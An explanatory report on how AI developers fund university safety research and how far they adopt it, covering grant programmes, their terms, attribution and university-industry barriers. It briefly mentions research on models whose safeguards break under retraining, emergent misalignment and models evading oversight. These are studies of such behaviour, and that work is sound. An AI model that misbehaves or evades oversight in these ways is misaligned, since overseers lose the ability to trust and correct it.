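# How AI developers adopt the university safety research they fund

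## Who funds the research, who does it and what counts as adoption

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train and release large general-purpose AI models. They research the safety of their models, as do many university groups. The companies support some of these groups through grants, fellowships, free use of models or payments into a shared fund. It is harder to trace how the results are used than who funded them. A developer can pay for research and never use it, cite a paper that changed nothing inside the company, or rebuild part of its training around work that it neither paid for nor mentions.

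### What safety research covers

Some definitions of AI safety research are broader than others. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute describes alignment, one part of the field, as the question of how to make AI do what people intend, without harmful side effects and under their control. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, use a broader definition that includes technical and policy work on any stage of a model's life, including its effects after release. The broader definition fits what developers pay for. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI offered $5 million for studies of how AI affects teenagers and filed the announcement, *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), under "Safety".

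The research can produce a method, a test or a finding about how models behave. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), a developer's call for proposals, contains an example of each:

- Data filtering is a method. Before training begins, a classifier (a model that sorts documents) goes through the text and removes whatever would teach the new model something dangerous, ideally without throwing out ordinary chemistry and biology as well.
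- TamperBench is a test. Researchers retrain a finished model in ways likely to break its safeguards, then measure how well the safeguards hold.
- Emergent misalignment is a finding. Training a model on one narrow harmful task can make it misbehave in areas that the training never touched.

TamperBench is also a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can run two models on the same tasks and compare their scores. Strauss and colleagues point out two weaknesses of fixed tasks: someone has to label every item in advance, so the test covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure, and the next model has almost certainly seen the items during training.

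Tampering is a particular worry with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, inspect and modify. This access also appeals to university groups, who can study the models' internals without asking a company first. However, results from an open-weight model may not hold for the closed models that developers sell.

### Who does the research

Strauss and colleagues counted safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025. Six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington) produced 795, and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) produced 383. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety papers than any of the six universities did. The sorting was rough because a language model did much of it from titles and abstracts. The six universities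 are also a small part of academia.

In a footnote that is more relevant to adoption, they report surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and the universities, although researchers constantly move between the two. Joint papers would be the easiest place to see an academic idea enter a company.

### Four ways of paying for it

**Some developers pay researchers directly.** OpenAI's operating company funds the teenage-development grants itself, and a panel of internal experts and advisers reviews the proposals. One criterion is whether the findings could become guidance for models, products or safeguards, so OpenAI considers possible uses before the work starts. Fellowships are another form of direct funding. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes one at Anthropic that provides mentoring and computing as well as money.

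The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, but its grants are closer to developer money than to independent philanthropy because its wealth depends on OpenAI's. It holds 26% of the company, a stake worth around $130 billion, as Observer reported in *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2024, before the restructuring that gave it those shares, it made a $950,000 research grant to Berkeley.

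**Developer money paid through a fund.** Someone other than the developer chooses the projects, and their independence from the developer varies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies have supported the AI Safety Fund, which started in October 2023 and is worth over $10 million. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and since then the fund has been managed directly by the Forum, an industry association founded by the same four companies.

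The Alignment Project keeps developers at more of a distance. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, created it and runs the selection, which picked 60 projects from more than 800 applications. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT and physicists at Stanford. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million fund. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says that its grant does not influence the selection and only lets the fund pay for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. That is plausible for a round in which the vetting came before the grant. However, Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, also sits on the project's advisory board, as Transformer noted in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Because the money is pooled, nobody can tell which of the 60 projects OpenAI paid for, so every university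 project among them counts as partly developer-funded.

Some companies support research in kind, with access or computing. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models further. Amazon's cloud business put £5 million of credits into the Alignment Project, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The sums can be far larger outside universities. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* puts the credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to that non-profit laboratory at £100 million each. Credits cannot pay a doctoral student's salary, and they steer projects towards the models or machines the donor sells. They may also cost the donor much less than their face value.

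**Public or philanthropic money.** Governments pay through research councils and bodies such as the UK institute. The most prominent philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend roughly $40 million within five months. Some of its money reaches academics through an intermediary, FAR.AI. *Funding groundbreaking research in AI safety*, from FAR.AI, describes a programme funded by a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy and lists a Berkeley researcher among the recipients.

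### Why money from outside the industry matters

Judging whether developer funding affects adoption requires a comparison with research funded by others, such as governments. If developers use one in ten of the university projects they fund and one in ten similar projects funded by governments, their funding has made no visible difference. If they use only one in fifty of the government-funded projects, their funding may have helped, or they may have picked projects they already wanted. A criterion such as OpenAI's, which rewards findings that could guide products, makes the second explanation plausible.

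It would be fairer to compare the funded proposals with those that were shortlisted but rejected. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so the other 41 had passed the same first screening. Following both groups for a few years would show something about the effect of the fund's money, though not about the effect of OpenAI's share of it.

The purpose of a grant also affects how its rate of use should be judged. OpenAI argues that companies are well placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, and that outsiders should pursue conceptual work that may fit no company's plans. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, likewise says that the fund complements the company's internal work. If that is the aim, a low rate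 of use in the first few years is to be expected, and it would be unfair to call it a failure.

Philanthropic money is an imperfect comparison, because much of it also has ties to AI. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and safety organisations are likely recipients. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.) Recipients have different rules about money from the AI industry. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while the research group Epoch AI accepts it from the large laboratories.

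Most of the money Coefficient Giving has spent so far came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, expects it to become one of two main channels for the new wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI, although its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told him that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that older donors such as Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI, but gives no figures. Public money is a cleaner comparison, but still an imperfect one, because the British government signed a strategic agreement with OpenAI in July 2025, the same month it launched the Alignment Project.

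### The stages of adoption

Adoption means a documented change in a developer's testing, training, deployment or policy that draws on outside research. A citation alone does not count. It helps to split the process into stages because each stage leaves different public evidence.

| Stage | What the developer does | Public evidence that could show it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
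| Noticed | Staff read or hear about the work | A citation in a company paper; a post by a member of staff | Whether anyone acted on it |
| Tested internally | Staff try it on the company's own models | A company paper with results; a staff statement | How many trials failed and went unreported |
| Used in evaluation | The company makes it part of its regular model testing | A score in a system card | Whether a bad score would have changed anything |
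| Used in training or deployment | The company changes how it builds a model, or the safeguards and rules around a product | A system card, a product document or a published policy | Whether the description is exact enough to match to one method |
| Kept in use | The company applies it again to later models | The same item in one system card after another | Whether an omission means that the company dropped it |

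A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. It is often the best public source on what happened before a release, but the developer writes it and decides what goes in. A reader can learn from it that a test took place but not what followed. Strauss and colleagues complain that developers acknowledge the risk of persuasion in system cards without describing safeguards to match.

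Adoption begins when a developer makes outside research part of its regular evaluations. Noticing a paper does not count, nor does a trial that leads to no further use. Adoption may also stop at evaluation, since a company can report scores on a university benchmark for years without ever changing how it trains a model because of them. A company can also skip a visible stage, for instance by building a method into a product without publishing any trial of it. Internal testing is the hardest stage to see, because outsiders cannot distinguish a developer that carefully tried an academic method and found that it did not work from one that never read the paper.

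### The attribution problem

Even a documented change may not reveal where the idea came from. Take an invented case. In 2024 a developer gives a university group a grant to work on dangerous answers from chatbots. In 2025 the group publishes a method in which a second, smaller model reads each answer before the user sees it. In 2026 the developer's system card describes a similar checker in its new product. At least three histories fit:

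- The company learned from the group. Its staff read the paper, tried the method and built it in.
- The company had the idea already. Its engineers had a prototype before the grant, which may be why they liked the proposal.
- Both learned from a third source, such as a paper from 2022 by people with no connection to either.

The public record of a grant, a paper and a system card can look the same whether the company learned from the university group, developed its checker independently or drew on a source that both used. Outsiders need more detailed evidence to distinguish these explanations. Specific details in common are stronger evidence than a shared idea. If the company's checker uses the group's code, or the same unusual cut-off score, the company probably learned from the group. A patent application older than the group's first draft would suggest that the company developed the idea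 independently. If rival developers that never funded the group introduced similar checkers at about the same time, a common source becomes more likely. A statement from the company's staff could settle the matter, but both the company and the university have reason to overstate the influence of research that the company funded.

Even if the company learned from the group, the grant may not have affected adoption, because the company's staff might have read the paper no matter who funded it. The grant made a difference if the research would not have happened without it, or if it put the company and the group in contact, so that the company noticed the work sooner or understood it better.

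It can be hard to tell which study led a developer to adopt a practice. On data filtering, Thinking Machines Lab cites both a study by O'Brien and colleagues and one that Anthropic published on its own alignment site in 2025. A developer that starts filtering its training data today could have taken the idea from either.

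## What developers' safety grants pay for and what they ask in return

A safety grant from an AI developer often pays for a year or less of a small team's work. In return, the researchers usually have to publish something at the end, such as a paper or a benchmark, and may have to send occasional short progress reports. The published terms of the main programmes do not require anyone at the company to read the results or try them on a model.

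### The main programmes

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, paid part of it. The grants came out of the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied the same problem. The AI Safety Fund had started two months earlier. OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project in February 2026. In *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Fellowship*, OpenAI (2026) invited outsiders to spend nearly five months on a project mentored by one of its researchers.

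| Programme | Money | Who could apply | Who runs it | What researchers owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million in total; $100,000 to $2 million each, or $150,000 for a graduate student | Academic groups, non-profits and individuals | OpenAI | A short email every quarter and public results |
| AI Safety Fund, second round | Over $5 million for 11 projects | Academic groups, non-profits, independent researchers and mission-driven companies | Meridian Institute, then the Frontier Model Forum | A project of a year or less on released models, with open results where that is safe |
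| The Alignment Project, first round | Over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI; typically £50,000 to £1 million each | Researchers worldwide, from many disciplines | UK AI Security Institute | A plan and budget that reviewers assess before the award |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | A monthly stipend, computing and model credits | Individuals from a range of fields | OpenAI, with workspace at Constellation in Berkeley | A substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset |

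Other developers appear to spend more on people than on projects. Campus Technology reported that Anthropic's fellows usually publish their research, and that Google and its DeepMind unit place students in their research teams for several months. A student who works beside company staff may be more likely to get an idea used than a professor with a grant, but Google's programmes cover AI in general, and only some of the work concerns safety. Anthropic also backed the Alignment Project from its launch, and Microsoft joined later, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

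OpenAI's NextGenAI offers $50 million in grants, computing and model access to universities including Harvard, Oxford and MIT, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches $50M grant program to help fund academic research*. The money is for research and education in general, so it does not belong in the table. Including it would greatly inflate OpenAI's apparent spending on university safety research. The awards that *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) described in August do not belong there either. They pay for studies of AI's economic and social effects, and the recipients Chalfant named are think tanks and policy groups.

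### Who chooses the topics

OpenAI chose the main topics for the Fast Grants and put three at the top of its list:

- Weak-to-strong generalisation is the study of what a capable model learns from a less capable teacher. People will be the less capable teachers if AI overtakes them.
- Interpretability means working out what happens inside a model, for example to build a lie detector for it.
- Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems on complex tasks.

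OpenAI also welcomed proposals on many other subjects, from honesty to test design, but applicants had good reason to start from the company's list.

The AI Safety Fund's calls were more specific. In its *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity, the fund sought benchmarks of whether models can find and exploit unknown security holes, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Every project had to focus on already released versions of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. This requirement excludes most pure theory and most work on small experimental models. It also means that much of the research tests the funders' own products, which makes the results easier for those companies to use but potentially more embarrassing.

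A company can influence a call for proposals without writing it. In its call on biosecurity, the AI Safety Fund (2024) recommended a paper by Anthropic, one of its funders, to applicants who wanted to study how models might evade oversight. The recommendation was reasonable, since Anthropic publishes a lot on the subject, but applicants who follow the reading list will tend to frame the problem the way Anthropic does.

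The topics in the Alignment Project are further from the companies' current methods. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training). Its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome of training easier to predict. To use it, a developer would have to change how it trains models, which would take far more work and money than running one more benchmark. This work fits OpenAI's wish for outside research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stop working.

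### Who picks the winners

OpenAI picked the Fast Grants winners and promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. Fast decisions are convenient for applicants but leave little time for outside referees.

The AI Safety Fund's administrator invited particular researchers to take part in its first round of grants, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The second round was an open competition that drew over 100 proposals for 11 awards, as the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported in December 2025. Only four of the 11 went to universities: the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto. The others went to companies and non-profits such as Apollo Research and FAR.AI. A developer's payment into such a fund is therefore a poor measure of how much it gives to universities.

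The Alignment Project had the most elaborate selection process. Its staff first screened every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the quality of the team. They then helped shortlisted applicants improve their budgets and their "theory of change", their account of how the research would have a practical effect. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the final versions.

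One fund scored proposals on "actionability", and the AI Safety Fund scored them on their potential for use in real-world settings. Neither listed a committed user among its criteria, so an applicant could score well by explaining convincingly how developers might use a method, even if no developer had agreed to try it.

### What researchers agree to

OpenAI asked very little of Fast Grants winners. In its answers to applicants' questions, it requested a brief quarterly email and expected winners to publish their results or otherwise make them available. Graduate students on the one-year fellowship would get $75,000 to live on and $75,000 for computing and research. OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money directly to the students so that they, not their universities, could decide how to spend it.

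The AI Safety Fund asked for more. Projects were limited to a year and a budget of $600,000, or $500,000 under its *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) call. A year is not long for a university group, especially if it has to hire someone first. Applicants also had to confirm in advance that they could sign the grant agreement. The cybersecurity call also required plans for getting feedback from other researchers and for handling dangerous findings. It favoured open-source licences, and anyone who wanted to restrict access had to explain why.

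OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) give an idea of how much discretion the company kept, though they cover a different scheme from the Fast Grants, which had their own terms that may differ. OpenAI could accept or reject any proposal at its sole discretion. Applicants kept the intellectual property in their proposals. OpenAI could use winners' names and project descriptions in its promotional material, but winners needed written approval to use OpenAI's name for anything except mentioning the award. The company could also end the arrangement if it decided that someone's participation put it or anyone else at risk of liability or harm.

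Under the publicity clause, OpenAI could benefit from good press as soon as it made the award, whatever became of the research, and it took on no duty to act on the findings.

### Who reads the results

Informal contact gave grantees their best chance of having someone at OpenAI read their work. The company promised to invite Fast Grants winners to a Slack workspace with its own researchers and other grantees, and it planned office hours where they could discuss their work. Both would have let academics ask what OpenAI had already tried, but OpenAI made no promise about how often its staff would take part.

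The Safety Fellowship has a firmer link to OpenAI because fellows work closely with mentors there, so at least one person at the company should know what each fellow found. Fellows receive credits for OpenAI's models but cannot use its internal systems, so a member of staff would have to try any method on those systems. Fellows do not usually have authority over product decisions, and Campus Technology noted that OpenAI had given no details of how the findings would be used in them.

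OpenAI's charity reported $7.6 million in grants, one employee and $14,076 in pay and benefits in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. One person could hardly have followed research at a dozen universities, so any serious assessment of it would have had to come from the company's researchers, who had their own work to do.

Publication makes the results available to every developer, but the programmes have so far published more about awards than about findings:

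- **Fast Grants.** OpenAI asked the winners to publish their own results. It does not appear to have collected them in one place.
- **AI Safety Fund.** The administrator promised in April 2024 to put research outcomes on the fund's website. The second-round announcement gives names and project titles, which is normal at that stage. On its current page about the fund, the Frontier Model Forum lists news about grants and funding calls and none about findings, though grantees may well have published elsewhere.
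- **The Alignment Project.** The UK AI Security Institute has published a full list of winners and described several of the projects. It announced the first awards only in 2026, so a lack of results says little yet.
- **Safety Fellowship.** The first fellows do not finish until 5 February 2027.

### The Fast Grants after the Superalignment team

Applications for OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* closed on 18 February 2024, according to the programme page. If OpenAI kept to its four-week response time, applicants had answers by mid-March. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May. Grantees who started in March would have sent their first quarterly email in June, after the team was gone, and a student who started a one-year fellowship then would have spent most of the year without it.

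The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, contributed to the announcement of the grants and left OpenAI that May. Leike went to Anthropic, so by the time a grantee had results to share, their best-informed reader may have been working for a competitor. If Anthropic later used the research, OpenAI's grant would have led to adoption by another company.

Neither OpenAI nor the grantees appear to have said publicly who took over the emails, the Slack workspace or the office hours. OpenAI still had other safety researchers, so some grantees may have kept a contact there, but most grantees probably lost contact with the people who had chosen their projects.

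The team may have been poorly placed to test outside work even before it closed. Citing unnamed sources, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that OpenAI never delivered the computing power it had promised for this research. If those sources were right, the team had little to spare for repeating a grantee's experiments.

The money is easier to trace than the contacts, but not completely. OpenAI closed the team in 2024, but its charity almost tripled its grants that year, from $2.6 million in 2023. Most of the money went to AI safety research, and more than a dozen universities received grants, according to AllMind's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring*. The largest grant, $1 million, went to the AI Safety Fund, which leaves at most $6.6 million for the Fast Grants. The rest of the $10 million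 could have come from the company, from Schmidt directly or from the charity in another year, or OpenAI may have awarded less than it announced.

It is also unclear how the student fellowships were paid. The charity reported no grants of more than $5,000 to individuals in the United States in 2024. Either the money went to universities, although OpenAI had hoped to pay some of it directly to students, or someone other than the charity paid it.

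It is also unclear how much of the money was OpenAI's. A commenter on a forum post, *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, claimed that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. OpenAI's 2023 tax return fits that claim, as the charity received $5.0 million in contributions that year, about half of the promised total, after just $1,611 the year before. But the money could have come from another donor or been for something else. If the commenter was right, OpenAI chose all the projects but paid at most half of the money.

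Most of the charity's awards were also modest. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a profile in a database of funders, gives the median grant as $110,000. That figure includes grants for journalism and for public input into AI, so it is not a median for safety research. The charity became much smaller after OpenAI created its for-profit business. Fortune (2026) reported that the charity's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million a year later.

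OpenAI announced the Safety Fellowship hours after an investigation in The New Yorker described the end of the Superalignment team and of a later team on readiness for highly capable AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI had dropped safety from the most significant activities listed in its tax filings. The returns partly support this. The 2023 return gives the charity's mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", and the 2024 return omits "safely". But the 2024 return also lists alignment and safety research among the work the charity had supported, so the change in wording did not mean an end to the grants.

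### Whether company money shapes the research

Concern about companies' influence on the academics they fund is older than these programmes. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. They found that more than half of the computer scientists whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had taken money from large technology companies. They argued that such funding helps companies look responsible, influence the questions researchers ask and find sympathetic academics. Their figures show how common these ties were, but not whether the funding changed anyone's conclusions.

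Most of the later evidence is about which topics researchers study. Strauss and colleagues found that companies' own safety papers increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, with less attention to problems that arise once people use the products. The Fast Grants had similar priorities, so they probably drew some academics toward the same topics. But the AI Safety Fund requires work on released models, and OpenAI's grants on teenage development cover the effects of products already in use.

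Money can also shape a field by making some methods affordable. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71% of them academics, on what stops them from doing research with human participants. The main obstacles were a lack of time, funding and access to participants. Benchmarks and simulations are cheaper, so researchers short of money may choose them even when a study of real users would give better evidence.

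This gives some support to the funders' argument that they pay for work that would otherwise not happen. The AI Safety Fund asked for uplift studies, which need human participants, and its grant to Morgan State University pays for a comparison of people doing cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and they asked people what held them back without tracking what researchers did once they had the money. The number of rejected applicants is even weaker evidence. It shows that demand for grants exceeds supply, but the winning proposals were probably also the most likely to find money elsewhere.

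OpenAI required no experience in alignment for a Fast Grant and particularly wanted people who were new to the subject. Those people were unlikely to have done the same research without the grant, which is beneficial if the topics were worth studying. But a company that wanted to draw academics towards its own interests would also fund newcomers. Which description is fairer depends on what the newcomers would have worked on instead, and the programmes do not collect that information publicly.

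The Fast Grants and the AI Safety Fund both expected public results, and their published terms give the companies no right to block a paper they dislike. The fund also told applicants that criticism of its funders would not rule out a grant. These terms protect researchers' conclusions but not their choice of topic, which comes first, and they cannot stop an academic who hopes for a second grant from softening a criticism. OpenAI's cybersecurity terms also let it end an arrangement over a risk of "liability or harm", which could worry someone who has found a serious flaw in an OpenAI product. There is no sign that OpenAI has used the clause against such a researcher.

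Independent administration is the best protection against developers' influence over research topics, and the Alignment Project is the most independently administered of the grant programs, despite the British government's ties to OpenAI.

The AI Safety Fund was never fully independent, and it is now less so. When the fund launched in 2023, Meridian planned to draw on the technical expertise of the Frontier Model Forum's member companies, according to a copy of the launch notice on Granted AI. The Forum, the companies' own association, used to describe the fund as "administered independently by Meridian Prime". It now manages the fund directly and will put the remaining money into narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks. In its notice about the second round, Meridian said only that the Forum would announce the winners, so Meridian may have chosen them before handing over the fund.

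The change may improve adoption. In its notice about the move, the AI Safety Fund praised the Forum for its close connection to leading developers and its ability to match research spending to new safety priorities. A manager who talks to the companies every week can choose projects their staff want and tell them when the results arrive. A government institute has to work harder to find company staff who will read the results, but it can pay for research that no company has asked for.

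## Why universities and companies find it hard to work together

Companies had trouble using university research long before AI developers began to fund it. Economists have written about the reasons since at least the 1980s, mostly in other industries. The science-industry gap is the difference between what universities discover and what companies use. A common explanation is that universities and firms have different goals, incentives and timescales (the two-worlds problem), so a project can succeed by the standards of one and be useless to the other.

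### Publishing first or keeping it secret

Much of this work starts from a distinction that *Toward a new economics of science* (Dasgupta and David, 1994) drew between two communities of researchers. Members of the first, called Science, want to add to the stock of public knowledge. Members of the second, called Technology, want to increase the income from privately held knowledge. Both may study the same thing, but a result about batteries could become a journal article at a university and a trade secret at a company.

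Academics get credit for being first, and they have to publish to claim it. Once a result is public, anyone can use it for free, so its discoverer cannot earn much by selling it and depends on the reputation it brings, which leads to jobs and grants. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) describe this rule of priority as an incentive to disclose. It also gives academics a reason to hurry, since a team that reports the same result a month later gets much less credit, and to choose problems that other academics admire.

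A company earns the most from a discovery while its competitors cannot copy it. It can keep the discovery secret, or patent it and reveal some of the details in exchange for a temporary monopoly. Even a company willing to share may want to wait until its product is on sale.

Dasgupta and David (1985) argued in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* that the conflict between the two sets of goals leaves science with a lasting need for public subsidy. By that reasoning, a developer's grant for open safety research is an unusual purchase, because competitors can use the results as soon as the company can.

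The origin of the phrase "two worlds" is less certain. *Does learning from prior collaboration help firms to overcome the 'two-worlds' paradox* (Hewitt-Dundas, Gkypali and Roper, 2019) credits it to a 2003 chapter by Bronwyn Hall. Judging by its title, that chapter is about copyright and patent protection for software and databases, so its two worlds may not be universities and firms. Hall also co-wrote an article that year on universities as research partners, which is closer to the subject.

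Hewitt-Dundas and her co-authors call the problem a paradox because universities seem to help firms innovate, yet firms rate that help rather poorly and find it hard to set up projects with universities. In their British data, only 12% of innovating firms had worked with a university, compared with 30% with customers and 28% with suppliers.

### How far apart the two sectors are

The contrast between companies and universities is easy to exaggerate. *Conflicting Logics?* (Sauermann and Stephan, 2013) uses a survey of more than 5,000 active researchers in the life and physical sciences to compare the two sectors on the kind of research people did, their working conditions, their preferences and how they disclosed results. Companies and universities differed greatly in the kind of research they did and in their use of patents, but scientists in companies also reported a lot of freedom and published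 a good deal. There were also large differences within each sector, for example between types of firm.

Sauermann and Stephan also tested whether the kind of research explains the other differences. It might, because nobody can plan basic research in detail, so it makes sense to give the people who do it more freedom. They found that the kind of research accounted for some of the gap in working conditions and disclosure, but that a considerable gap remained between people doing the same kind of work. They attribute the remaining gap to differences in the missions and values of companies and universities, much as Dasgupta and David had argued. If so, a company that hires scientists to do basic research would still differ from a university in working conditions and disclosure.

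Their survey predates today's AI developers, which in some ways resemble universities more than most companies do. These developers publish many safety papers and often exchange staff with academia. A safety researcher at one of them may well have more in common with a professor than with the colleague who decides when a product goes on sale.

The same divide can exist inside a company. OpenAI's Superalignment team shared its grantees' interests but reportedly never got the computing power it was promised. A method can pass easily from a university to a developer's safety team and then fail to reach the people who build the product.

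Differences in goals do not always cause conflict. In *The motivations, institutions and organization of university-industry collaborations in the Netherlands*, Bodas Freitas and Verspagen (2017) examined 30 Dutch projects and concluded that partners can often find a technical aim and a way of organising the work that suit both. A firm that is developing a product is a good match for a professor who wants to see whether a theory works in practice, but a worse match for one who wants to open up a new field, because the firm needs something it can use soon.

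The funder can also affect the match. Bodas Freitas and Verspagen cite research on collaborations between firms, which found that projects with European Union funding were more exploratory and had fewer conflicts, but involved more paperwork and less intense contact. In the Alignment Project, a government institute stands between the developers and the academics, which may similarly reduce both conflict and contact.

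### Two kinds of barrier

The most useful way of sorting the difficulties comes from Bruneel, D'Este and Salter (2010), in *Investigating the factors that diminish the barriers to university-industry collaboration*. They asked British firms about two kinds of barrier:

- **Orientation-related barriers** come from different research aims, time horizons and working practices. The survey asked whether university research was too close to pure science, whether academics took too long a view and lacked urgency, and whether the two sides misunderstood each other's expectations and ways of working.
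- **Transaction-related barriers** come from contracts, intellectual property, confidentiality and university administration. The survey asked about disputes over royalties and secrecy, about rules set by universities or government funders, and about university liaison offices that oversell research or expect too much. A further item, scored in reverse, covered liaison offices that were missing or hard to notice.

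A firm scored one point for each barrier it agreed it had faced, so the first scale ran from zero to three and the second from zero to four.

An orientation-related barrier arises when the two sides want different things from the research, such as when a company needs a new safety test in six months and a professor offers a three-year doctoral project on the theory behind such tests. A transaction-related barrier arises when they negotiate the terms, and it can ruin a project that everyone involved wants. For example, they might settle on a six-month project, only for the university's lawyers to spend four of those months negotiating who will own the software.

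In practice the two kinds of barrier overlap. Hewitt-Dundas and her co-authors point out that an argument over a patent may really be about whether the academics can publish. They also describe how universities became more protective of their inventions after the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, an American law that encouraged them to commercialise research, and after similar changes elsewhere. Some transaction-related barriers therefore exist because universities have become more like companies in wanting to own the results.

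### What lowers the barriers

Bruneel and colleagues studied which firms had less trouble working with universities. They approached 3,119 organisations that had taken part between 1999 and 2006 in research projects funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. Just under 20% replied, and the regressions used 503 observations.

They tested three possible remedies: experience, breadth and trust. Experience was the total number of months a firm had spent on collaborative projects between 1991 and 2004, according to the funder's records. Breadth was the number of ways, out of seven, in which the firm dealt with universities, from joint research and consultancy to student placements. Trust was based on the respondent's ratings of four statements. The table gives the standardised coefficients from the conference version of the study. A negative coefficient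 means that firms with more of the remedy reported fewer barriers.

| Remedy | Orientation-related barriers | Transaction-related barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in university partners | −0.75 | −0.37 |
| Experience of joint research | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Breadth of contact | −0.06 | +0.12 |

The abstract of the published article reports the same pattern. Greater trust was associated with fewer barriers of both kinds. Experienced firms had slightly less trouble with academics' aims and timescales but just as much with contracts and administrators. Firms with many kinds of contact with universities had slightly less trouble with the academics but more with the administration, probably because each new type of contact involves another office and set of forms.

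The researchers split the seven kinds of contact into two groups. One group, which included training, recruitment and student placements, was associated with fewer orientation-related barriers. The other, which included joint research, contract research and consultancy, had no clear effect on those barriers. Both groups were associated with more transaction-related barriers. People who spend time together on teaching or a placement may come to understand each other better than a contract requires them to.

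The coefficient for trust is 15 times as large as the one for experience, but this comparison overstates the effect of trust. The same person rated trust and the barriers in the same questionnaire, so someone annoyed with a university would probably rate both badly. Trust may also result from an easy project rather than cause it. The data on experience came from separate records, which makes its small effect more believable, though those records left out work the firm had paid for privately.

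The survey also measured firms' opinions of universities, and nobody checked whether firms that reported fewer barriers used more research. All the firms had already worked with a university on at least one public project, so the sample excluded firms that had been put off altogether, which may have faced the worst barriers.

### What firms learn from working with universities

Hewitt-Dundas and colleagues studied firms' behaviour rather than their opinions. They used 2004–2012 data from the UK Innovation Survey, which asks thousands of firms every two years about their new products and partners. Some firms answered more than once, so the researchers could see whether those that worked with a university in one period did so again in the next.

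They estimated three things together: whether a firm innovated at all, whether it worked with a university, and whether it launched a product before any competitor. Separate estimates could have been misleading. For example, an ambitious manager might both seek out a university and launch more new products, and the effect of the manager's ambition would then be attributed to the university. The full model used about 65,000 observations, but the estimates of what firms learned from past partners are based on about 6,300 observations of innovating firms that had answered two surveys in a row.

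Firms that had worked with a university were 22 percentage points more likely to do so in the next period. That is a huge effect when only about one innovating firm in eight works with a university at all. Other kinds of experience made much less difference:

- Past work with consultants raised the chance of working with a university by 3.4 points on average, and by 7.2 points among large firms.
- Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, consultants made no clear difference, but past work with customers raised the chance by 3.1 points.
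- Having launched a product ahead of competitors raised it by 3.0 points.

Learning may not account for all 22 points. The survey did not identify the university, so a firm could have stayed with one partner or moved to another. A long project could also appear in two surveys and look like a decision to collaborate again. The researchers tried to account for this by using collaborations from two to five years before the current period, and they still found the effect. But some firms may consistently need universities more than others do, without getting any better at working with them.

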